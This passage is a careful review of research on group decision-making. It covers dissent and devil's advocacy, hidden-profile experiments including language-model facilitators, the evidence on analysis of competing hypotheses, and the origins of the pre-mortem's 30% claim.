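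Nemeth's experiments also don't show whether objections improve judgment, because they measured only the thinking that objections prompted. No one knows the right compensation in the injury case, and considering both sides is an improvement only if the original view deserved doubt. A person who hears an objection, answers it and becomes more confident may be reasoning well. The second experiment comes closer to measuring something useful because it scored the solutions people could think of, but a manager still has to pick one.

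### Looking for evidence, and giving up on losing investments

If real disagreement makes people more open-minded, they should look for different evidence. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested this in *Productive conflict in group decision making* with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They asked each person which alternative they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either all members agreed or one differed from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. It did less than real disagreement to prevent a one-sided search for evidence, and the researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation.

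However, the experiment's 201 people made only 67 groups of three, about 17 for each combination of disagreement and technique, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from devil's advocacy. A balanced search for evidence can help a group reach a correct conclusion, but it doesn't guarantee one.

Real and assigned dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more money into it. They had three-person groups allocate money between two alternatives over several decisions, again varying whether members had agreed beforehand and whether one of them played devil's advocate. The tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This may be because the assigned role makes criticism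 legitimate, which makes it easier for members to voice doubts they already have but doesn't help when everyone agrees. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the behaviour was rational, because persisting after a loss is sometimes the right decision.

### Facts that no single member has

None of these experiments can show that dissent makes groups more accurate, because none had a correct answer to check against. Psychologists can test accuracy with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone. Real organisations face such problems. The 9/11 Commission found that different agencies held clues to the plot but none had assembled the full picture.

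Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, some good (can concentrate for long periods) and some bad (is said to be a know-it-all), which earlier raters had judged about equally important. The researchers spread the attributes like this:

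| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members have | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Further facts that each member alone has | 2 bad | 2 good |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| All the facts together | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Before the discussion, C looks like the worst candidate to every member, but the combined facts make C clearly the best. In a pretest, 87% of people who saw the whole file chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

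Groups usually fail at such tasks. They spend their time on facts that everyone already has, because more people can mention them, and members repeat facts that support their own preference. In the first hidden-profile experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were scattered. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but groups with two opposed factions were right 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that started in agreement.

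Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected that Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment had not created much disagreement. It tried to do so by giving people different facts, but at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of preferences. In a 2002 experiment by some of the 2006 team, groups whose members all preferred different options did well, but there were only three options, so one of the three members always preferred the right one. For the 2006 experiment, the researchers therefore used four candidates and asked each student for a preference before forming groups. This let them create groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong.

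| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and nobody prefers the right candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the right candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the best evidence that dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong, but it is statistically fragile. If one fewer of the 46 groups had succeeded, the difference from the first row would have missed the usual threshold for significance. The jump from 26% to 62% is much more secure, but the researchers could not choose which students would see merit in C on partial information, and those students may have been better judges or more persuasive. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed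 with one another.

Videotapes of the discussions suggest how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. The groups that disagreed therefore said more about C, even when none of their members had wanted C. In one group that agreed, members compared preferences and stopped without mentioning any facts.

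Klocke (2007) concludes that, in general, groups make better decisions when they process more of the relevant information. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that more discussion is not enough by itself, since other hidden-profile experiments increased it without improving the choices. They suggest that members also have to become less biased towards shared facts and their own preferences.

The gain came from pooling facts, so it is a limited guide to an organisation's other problems. The researchers had designed the task so that each group held all the facts it needed, and they had told the students that one candidate was clearly best and that each member had information the others lacked. A committee assessing an unfamiliar risk has no such assurance, and if nobody in the room knows the decisive fact, a longer discussion can't bring it out. Even among groups whose members genuinely disagreed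 and together held all the facts, about three-quarters of those with no advocate for the right candidate chose wrongly.

Assigned criticism can also help teams pool information. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that teams using devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams using free discussion, though they also had more personal friction. The researchers advise managers to use the technique only in teams that are already good at constructive criticism, and they warn that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover. They did not compare assigned critics with real dissenters, so their finding is compatible with Nemeth's. Schwenk's meta-analyses, which favoured devil's advocacy over plain expert advice, do not settle that comparison either, so an assigned critic may be better than none but still worse than someone who disagrees.

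### Language models as devil's advocates

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can produce objections on demand and has no standing in the group to lose. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a hidden profile task with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group used an online text chat to choose among three candidates for a faculty job. All participants knew that the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four such ratings and B and C had three each, but the researchers had divided the facts so that one member's share favoured A, another's B and another's C.

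A third of the groups talked without help. In another third, a language model sent messages to the whole group, and in the rest it messaged each member privately. After new messages arrived, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message in favour of a rival to the emerging choice. If the best score was above 70, the model wrote the message and the system sent it. The model's only information about the candidates' ratings came from what members had typed.

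Without the model's help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose A unanimously. When the model wrote to the group, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did so, and the result was the same when it wrote to individuals. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either form of help, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be small or very large. The unaided groups did about as well as groups that picked one member's first choice at random, since one member in three started with information that favoured A.

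The study's design can't show that the machine devil's advocate produced this result, because every group that had help had access to all three interventions, and no group got devil's advocate messages alone. Summaries reached nearly all participants, while devil's advocate messages reached 56% of those with private help and 76% of those with group help. We also can't isolate the effect by comparing groups that received a devil's advocate message with those that did not, because the model was more likely to send one when members agreed quickly, and such groups probably differ in other ways.

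The summaries are a strong rival explanation. The researchers instructed the model to list how many exceptional, good and average ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. The right answer was the candidate with the most exceptional ratings, so the summary gave members the counts they needed to compare candidates on the ratings they had disclosed. In the group version, the researchers also told the model which criteria each member had private information about, so it could direct its nudges well. A facilitator in a real meeting would seldom know who was holding back which kind of fact.

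Some of the gain may reflect agreement more than insight. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and groups with help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best candidate. All three members had done so in 15 of the unaided groups, 19 of the groups with a shared model and only 12 of those with private messages. Among the groups in which no member had seen enough, 1 of the 8 without help and 6 of the 11 with help still voted for A. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the private messages did not work mainly by bringing out more facts. Córdova and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Alsobay and others found that a language-model facilitator increased information sharing without reliably improving accuracy.

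The members of each group had different first preferences, so the model was adding criticism to existing disagreement, much as in the groups where escalation fell. The experiment therefore can't show how a machine critic would affect a committee whose members all favour the same wrong answer, the situation in which 93% of the student groups failed in 2006.

Earlier work on machine critics mostly measured something other than accuracy. One exception is a 2024 study in which Chiang and colleagues tested a language-model devil's advocate on risk predictions. Han and Martelaro describe the result as better decisions under the right conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus the seniors appeared to control. Each group did one task alone and one with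 GPT-4o, which objected to the majority view about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 and satisfaction with the process from 5.10 to 5.55. The juniors' sense that they could speak safely did not change significantly. In the older experiments, groups with human critics were usually less satisfied than groups that sought consensus, so a machine critic may be less unpleasant than a human one. However, the tasks had no correct answer, and people can be more satisfied with a worse decision.

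Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. Some students reviewed their own proposals, some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and some received objections from an AI agent. Both the written steps and the agent led to more reconsideration and more improvements than unguided review. The agent's main advantage over the written steps was that students generated and discarded more ideas. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from having a structured reason to look again, which written instructions can provide without a challenger who believes the objection.

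*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group member with a private doubt send it to a language model, which rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. This should help people raise objections, since the doubter takes no social risk. But it bears on Nemeth's argument because it makes a sincere objection appear to come from an assigned critic. If listeners discount role-players, the objection may become much less persuasive. The paper describes a system but does not yet report an experiment, so nobody has measured whether the extra objections make up for any loss of persuasiveness.

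If Nemeth's explanation is right, people will probably discount machine critics too, because they know someone instructed the model to object. The experiments by Córdova, by Lee, and by Han and Martelaro can't test this, because they did not compare the model's objections with the same objections from a person who believed them. Debates in which AI systems argue opposite sides raise separate questions, because a judge has to decide which side is right.

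### Disagreement in working teams

The main evidence against encouraging dissent comes from meta-analyses of teams outside these experiments, which link disagreement to worse performance in some settings. In the best known, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse, whether the conflict was over the work or personal. They also describe earlier theorists' argument that a low level of conflict makes people confront problems and consider other perspectives, and that without it a team may not notice its own inefficiency.

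Much of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure conflict. In a typical field study, team members fill in a questionnaire about how much they argue, and researchers compare the answers with the team's results. A team may argue because its project is failing, and members who know that it failed may remember more arguments. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies that linked recalled dissent to better decisions. They point out that people's theories about what makes a group succeed can influence what they remember, and that such studies hardly allow conclusions about cause. The criticism applies equally to studies that found harm. Where experimenters created the disagreement themselves, as in the pilot task, it came before the better choice.

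The field evidence still shows a harm that the experiments were poorly suited to detect. The students choosing a pilot did not have to work together afterwards, and Córdova's groups were strangers who exchanged messages for about eight minutes. A team that has to carry out its decision can lose more from resentment than it gains from a slightly better choice, and Waddell and colleagues did find more friction in their devil's advocacy teams. Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009) concluded in their review, *Dissent as a facilitator*, that more research was needed on how organisations can best use dissent.

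A panel that reviews an analysis, reports its objections and disbands has little need to preserve harmony, so the case for choosing members who already disagree is stronger than it is for a permanent team. But the panel has to identify those members before it starts work, by asking people separately for written views as the 2006 researchers did, because dissenters may keep quiet once they have heard everyone else agree.

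## Does analysis of competing hypotheses make analysts more accurate?

Richards Heuer meant analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to give analysts working alone some of the discipline that a dissenting colleague would provide. In 2004, after the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq, Congress required American agencies to use such techniques, and British intelligence also teaches ACH. But in a randomised trial on a problem with a known answer, professional analysts trained in ACH were right about as often as untrained colleagues. Most other experiments also found little benefit, though many were small or measured something other than accuracy.

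### Heuer's eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the version that trainers at a British intelligence organisation were teaching. It has eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, defined so that only one can be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
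3. Draw a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. In each cell, mark whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant, and use a double mark if the item is especially compelling.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to separate the hypotheses, and consider whether to merge or add any.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks for each hypothesis. The one with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
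6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is relative to the others, and why the rejected ones failed.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

At step 5, an inconsistent item scores one point and a highly inconsistent item scores two. The analyst then adjusts for credibility, so a highly inconsistent item scores 2.8 if its credibility is high and 1.4 if it is low. Consistent items score nothing.

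Heuer took this rule from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper argued that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But intelligence questions are usually about a single case, such as whether a particular country is building a weapon, and one contrary report seldom settles them.

Still, ranking hypotheses by their number of inconsistent items can give the right order under some conditions. Suppose the hypotheses start out equally probable and the items of evidence are independent of one another. Suppose also that an item would almost certainly turn up if a hypothesis consistent with it were true, and would turn up one time in ten if a hypothesis inconsistent with it were true. The evidence then has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under a hypothesis with two inconsistent items and about 0.001 under one with three,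 so the hypothesis with fewer inconsistent items is always more likely.

### Why counting contrary evidence can mislead

The task Dhami and colleagues used breaks those conditions. Analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. His captors had picked him at random, so before any evidence, the probability that he belonged to each tribe was that tribe's share of the population, its base rate. The analysts also learned how common 12 features were in each tribe and which of them the prisoner had. For example, he spoke a language called Zimban, as did 75% of people in two of the tribes and 25% in the other two. A truth serum guaranteed that his answers were accurate.

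Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities:

P(tribe | evidence) = P(tribe) × P(evidence | tribe) / P(evidence)

The researchers assumed that the features are independent within each tribe, so P(evidence | tribe) is the product of 12 percentages. Dividing a tribe's correct probability by its base rate shows what the evidence alone contributed. The table's last column counts an item as contrary when fewer than half of the tribe's members would match the prisoner on it, which is one reasonable way to apply Heuer's rule.

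| Tribe | Base rate | Effect of the evidence | Correct probability | Contrary items out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | × 1.6 | 8% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | × 0.75 | 15% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | × 1.5 | 46% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | × 0.7 | 31% | 7 |

On the evidence alone, Acanda, the rarest tribe, is as likely as Conda, the right answer. Conda is much more likely only because it has six times as many members. An analyst who used only the base rates would also go wrong, by choosing Dengo, so a correct answer requires both the evidence and the base rates. ACH has no step for using base rates.

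Counting the items of evidence against each tribe produces a three-way tie between Acanda, Bango and Conda, although the prisoner is more than five times as likely to be from Conda as from Acanda. It also ranks Dengo last, when it is the second most likely. Giving two points to any feature of the prisoner that only 10% of a tribe shares doesn't change the ranking, because the totals become 7, 7, 7 and 9.

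The prisoner had a job and lacked high socio-economic status. Both facts are unusual in every tribe, so an analyst at step 4 might decide that they don't help distinguish the tribes and delete them. If the 10% features get double points, Conda then wins with 3 points against 5 for each of the others, but with single points the three-way tie remains. The deleted facts were informative, since each was true of 25% of Acanda and Bango but only 10% of Conda and Dengo. Whether ACH gives the right answer here therefore depends on choices that its instructions leave to the analyst.

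Small differences in marking can also reverse a ranking even when analysts agree about the evidence. Suppose three analysts all think that five items weigh mildly against one hypothesis and three items weigh strongly against another. All three give each mild item one point. The first analyst gives each strong item two points, so the totals are 5 and 6. The second gives two points to only two of the strong items and one to the third, so the totals are 5 and 5. The third saves two-point marks for even stronger evidence and gives each strong item one point, so the totals are 5 and 3. The three analysts would report different conclusions.

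### The trial with fifty analysts

Dhami and colleagues gave the tribe problem to 50 analysts attending their regular training at the British organisation. On average, the analysts were about 28 years old and had worked in the role for 14 months. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of ACH training before the task and were told to use the eight steps. The other half, who were trained after the task, could work however they liked, but their instructions asked them to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most useful evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. That is close to step 7, so the comparison group also had some structure.

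| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion survived a change of assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
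| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Guessing among four tribes would be right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts also ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial gain or loss in accuracy from training, since the difference of three percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points. The finding about base rates is much firmer, and it is what one would expect if analysts focus on a grid that has no place for base rates. Yet half of the untrained group did use them and still chose the right tribe no more often, so noticing the relevant information was not enough.

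ACH training helped analysts with the first step of a review, raising objections. They overlooked less evidence, and far more of them asked whether their conclusion depended on a shaky assumption, as their instructions had told them to. But they had trouble using what they found. Only five of the 25 followed Heuer's rule of counting only contrary evidence, while 19 combined contrary and supporting evidence. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own grid. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 analysts who applied their scoring rule consistently were right, compared with 9 of the 29 who did not. Five people are too few to prove anything, but if consistent scoring does improve accuracy, a technique that makes scoring less consistent would make analysts less accurate.

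Because most of the trained analysts departed from the method, the trial measured the effect of ACH training more than the effect of ACH itself. That may be the more useful measure, since departures seem to be common. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 report by Trent, Voshell and Patterson that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. They also point out that the British defence ministry's own handbook changes the scoring. Analysts give each piece of evidence 0 to 4 points for how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the points. This is a different method, and arguably a better one because it also counts supporting evidence.

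### What the same analysts did with probabilities

After the main task, the same analysts stated a probability for each tribe, and for the prisoner being friendly or hostile. The probabilities for the four tribes should have summed to 100%, but they summed to 154% on average among untrained analysts and 177% among trained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the question had only two answers, friendly or hostile, both groups' totals were close to 100%.

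The researchers measured accuracy by how far each probability was from the correct one. Untrained analysts were off by 21 percentage points on average and trained analysts by 26, a difference that could again be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points.

Training did clearly improve one thing, analysts' ratings of how useful each of the 12 items was. The average correlation between these ratings and a mathematical measure of how much each item helps to identify the tribe was 0.68 for trained analysts and 0.17 for the rest. Among untrained analysts, those who rated the items better also gave better probabilities, but this was not true among trained analysts. Perhaps analysts who work across the grid one item at a time learn a lot about each item but then combine them with a crude rule.

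The researchers then tried to improve the analysts' finished answers. They first adjusted each person's probabilities by the smallest amount that would make them sum to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment cut the average miss for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, and the gap between the trained and untrained groups almost disappeared. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 cut the miss to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Averaging in groups of three produced most of the gain from averaging.

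Those gains look less impressive beside two simple strategies. Someone who ignored the evidence and wrote 25% for every tribe would have missed by 13.5 points, less than the average analyst did even after adjustment. Someone who copied the base rates from the briefing would have missed by 9.5 points, about the same as the adjusted average of 50 professionals. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a comparable amount, because it pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. It did bring out some real knowledge, though, since larger groups of analysts came closer to the right order of the four tribes and larger groups of random answers did not. These results come from a single problem with one set of correct probabilities, so the size of the gains may not carry over to other problems.

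### Tests on confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, and several experiments measured that bias instead of accuracy. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research corporation to explain the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible explanations were a crewman ramming powder bags too hard, static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations. Half of them used an ACH grid throughout, rating each item from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for).

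Most participants agreed on which explanation an item favoured, but they gave more weight to items that supported what they already believed. Across the whole sample, confidence in an explanation after one round correlated with how strongly people thought the next round supported it. Among the 12 people without experience in intelligence analysis, this correlation was much lower for ACH users (0.19) than for the others (0.77). Among the 12 with experience, it was 0.30 for ACH users and 0.18 for the others, which was not a significant difference. ACH also did not make people more willing to abandon their first choice.

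The result for inexperienced people comes from seven who used ACH and five who did not. The researchers' test treated each person's nine correlated data points as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result look firmer than it is. People without ACH also rated all the evidence at the end, when they already had a final opinion to defend. The researchers concluded that this timing probably did not matter, but they could check this only with experienced analysts. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

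Later studies were larger or better controlled, and less favourable. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) asked 191 law students to assess a suspect's guilt and choose further evidence to collect. Some were trained in ACH, while others were only told about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and they ended with similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the grid. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) report in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

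Professional analysts may be less prone than Heuer supposed to the bias ACH is meant to correct, which would limit how much it can help. In another study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets judged problems where the evidence was already marked for consistency with each hypothesis. The researchers designed the problems so that participants' choices would show which marks they counted. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% counted only support, and 15% counted only contradiction, as ACH prescribes. When the researchers changed the credibility of the evidence enough to favour a different answer, nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their minds, but only three of the nine who counted contradiction alone did.

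### Uncertain evidence

Analysts working on the tribe problem had exact percentages and were told to trust every fact, which is never possible with real intelligence. Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the evidence more realistic. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or an independent street artist. Each case had a background check, described as "likely" or "highly likely" to be right, and reports from two informants, each with a NATO rating. The rating combines a letter for the source's reliability with a number for the information's credibility, and A1 is the best possible.

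Nobody could say whether a fictional suspect was really in a gang, so the researchers tested whether people followed from their own premises. They first asked each participant what probability "likely" or "A1" conveyed, and then worked out what those answers implied for each case. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, the weakest rating to mean 55% and A1 to mean 95%. If the background check and the weak informant both point to a street artist and the A1 informant points to a gang member, the odds for a street artist are

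(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19

which is a probability of about 16%. By this person's own standards, the suspect is 84% likely to be a gang member.

People who used an ACH grid gave probabilities no closer to those their own premises implied than people who did not. In both groups, the answer people thought more likely was the one their premises favored about 65% of the time. Both groups were also far too cautious. The probabilities their premises implied were on average 33 points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave, once adjusted to sum to 100%, were only 13 points away.

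Each case also had a twin with the labels swapped, so a consistent person would have given mirrored answers. ACH users' answers to the twins were inconsistent by 22 points on average and the others' by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also tended to give weight to worthless evidence. Reports they had rated as no better than a coin toss moved their marks about a third as much as reports they considered certain. These participants were not analysts and had only brief instruction, so experienced users might do better on both counts.

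ACH can also lead analysts to count related evidence more than once. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with Irwin in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. People's judgments also became less coherent after they used ACH, and groups' averaged judgments became less accurate. Double counting is a serious danger in intelligence work. Part of the case for invading Iraq depended on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his claims about biological weapons. If several reports trace back to one such source, an analyst who gives each report its own row in the grid will count the same false claim several times.

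### Different layouts and looser steps

If the combining step is the weak point, a better layout might help. One experiment gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in one of three formats. Some saw the standard ACH grid, with the hypotheses across the top, some saw the grid turned on its side, with one hypothesis per row, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis. Only those with the turned grid were significantly less likely to choose the hypothesis that merely had the most supporting evidence. With each hypothesis on its own row, readers don't have to remember its marks while looking at the others. The problems had no true answer, so the experiment showed which evidence people counted but not whether they would be right more often.

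Another approach is to give analysts more freedom. A web application called TRACE provides tools for structuring an argument but lets people use them in any order. Its designers compared it with a technique that imposed a fixed order of steps and with unaided reasoning, using American graduates recruited online. Coders rated the TRACE users' reasoning best. The experiment departed from Heuer's method by leaving out the grid and using supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses, so it provides little evidence about ACH itself. The coders' ratings are also closer to the judges' ratings in the devil's advocacy studies than to a score against ground truth.

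### The case for keeping ACH

A 2024 review, which Mandel co-wrote, found seven articles reporting six experiments on ACH. It concluded that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may do harm, though some parts of it might help. It advised agencies to stop requiring ACH. Mandel also worked on the British trial and both experiments with Karvetski, so he was partly reviewing his own work. But the experiments by Whitesmith and by Maegherman and colleagues, which he did not work on, also found no advantage for ACH.

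The most favourable evidence on accuracy is older. Folker (1999) gave intelligence analysts two problems with correct answers, and Cheikes and colleagues report that ACH helped them find the right answer to one but not the other. Coulthart (2017) reviewed 12 core structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and that the evidence for it was highly credible. That seems generous, because the experiments available to him were small and had mixed results, and the British trial had not yet appeared. An American government manual of 2009 calls ACH highly effective when there is a large amount of data, but cites no study. RAND, an American policy research institute, found in 2016 that intelligence agencies had done little to assess whether structured techniques worked. So practitioners' confidence doesn't come from records of how often ACH users were right.

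Heuer himself objected to judging ACH by accuracy. In a 2009 lecture to the National Academies, he argued that an estimate is only a probability and depends on what people know at the time, so the quality of the analysis is a better standard. This is reasonable for a single estimate, since a good analyst who says 70% will be wrong three times in ten. It is much less convincing when a group of analysts works on a problem with known probabilities, because a wrong answer there can't be blamed on bad luck.

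Another defence of the method is that a grid leaves a record, so a supervisor can see which items the analyst considered and which ones the conclusion depends on. Someone else could then find a mistake even if the analyst's first answer were no better. The British trial gives this argument mixed support. Trained analysts overlooked fewer items and were much more likely to check whether their conclusion held under different assumptions. But 9 of the 25 reached a conclusion that differed from their grid, so a supervisor checking those grids would have been reviewing reasoning the analysts had not followed.

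Heuer also thought that a shared grid would help colleagues see where they disagreed and make the argument less personal. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for or against this. The closest test, by Convertino and colleagues (2008), used nine groups of three students. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members held similar beliefs, which fits the hidden-profile results on genuine disagreement. But all nine groups used ACH, so the study can't show what ACH added.

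Defenders can fairly complain that the best-controlled experiment is also the least realistic, because its task supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that fails when the facts are complete and exact is unlikely to succeed when they are ambiguous or deceptive. They are probably right about the scoring rule, which would have less reliable evidence to work with. Their reply is weaker for steps 1 and 2, in which the analyst tries to think of other explanations and of evidence that ought to exist but doesn't. Those steps could not have helped in the tribe problem, but they could matter a great deal on an open question.

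The little evidence on whether ACH helps people think of more hypotheses is discouraging. Kretz and colleagues tested 27 junior engineers without analytic experience, and those using ACH did not consistently generate more hypotheses than those using two other techniques. No researcher in these experiments had professional analysts list their own hypotheses for a real case and then checked whether the true one was included. That would have been the critical test for the 2002 Iraq estimate, because analysts using ACH can't favour the possibility that Iraq had no chemical or biological stockpiles unless someone has listed it as a hypothesis.

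## Do pre-mortems uncover real flaws or only lower confidence?

The pre-mortem is meant to help people think of possibilities that nobody has listed, the step where ACH helps least. In experiments, people who imagine that a plan has failed usually become less confident in it than people who evaluate it in other ways, and they sometimes list more reasons for failure. Two small studies suggest that some of those reasons are real flaws. In one, army cadets who used the exercise made fewer mistakes in the field. But in larger experiments, people tended to blame imagined failures on things they could not control, and they did no more than others to prevent failure.

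### The exercise and the idea behind it

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out a procedure that Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises in five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason for the failure they can think of, including ones they would normally leave out for reasons of politeness or office politics.
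4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem, reviewers assume that a plan has already failed and explain why, whereas in an ordinary review they consider what might go wrong. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Reviewers who are asked whether a plan might fail can say "probably not" and stop thinking, but those who are told that it failed have to supply a cause.

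Pre-mortems also change what counts as good behaviour in a meeting. McDermott (2023) describes a class that Klein taught in 2022. When Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments on the plan, nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. At a pre-mortem Klein had run two decades earlier, she had felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. That pressure gets people talking, but it encourages clever objections whether or not they are sound.

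Klein's own examples show the exercise working well. In a military software project, a previously silent team member said during the pre-mortem that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. In another project, a pre-mortem revealed that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, a problem nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting. In both cases, somebody in the room already had the decisive fact, as in a hidden profile, and the others could easily check it once they heard it. A worry about how a foreign government will behave in five years would be much harder to check.

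### What the 30% figure measured

Advocates of the pre-mortem often claim that it makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The number comes from *Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

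Klein's article turned this count of reasons into a claim about accuracy, saying that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still describes a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study that used a written pre-mortem in clinics, describes the result as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which makes it a claim about predicting what will happen.

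A team that would have listed ten reasons lists thirteen, but the study doesn't show whether the extra three are serious risks, trivial ones or restatements of the first ten.

Mitchell and her colleagues also separated two parts of the pre-mortem, imagining a later time and treating the outcome as certain. Certainty mattered more, and people gave longer explanations that relied more on specific episodes when an event was described as certain, whether it was in the past or the future. A facilitator who asks people to picture the project a year from now, but doesn't say how it turned out, may therefore lose most of the effect. The time setting may still influence what kind of cause people name. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* found that the passage of time changes how lasting people think the causes of real or imagined successes and failures are.

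A specific scenario, such as "the supplier goes bankrupt in March after losing its largest customer", gives a manager something to investigate. It may also sound more convincing than "the supplier goes bankrupt", but it is less probable because every added detail also has to be true.

### Confidence falls, and then rises

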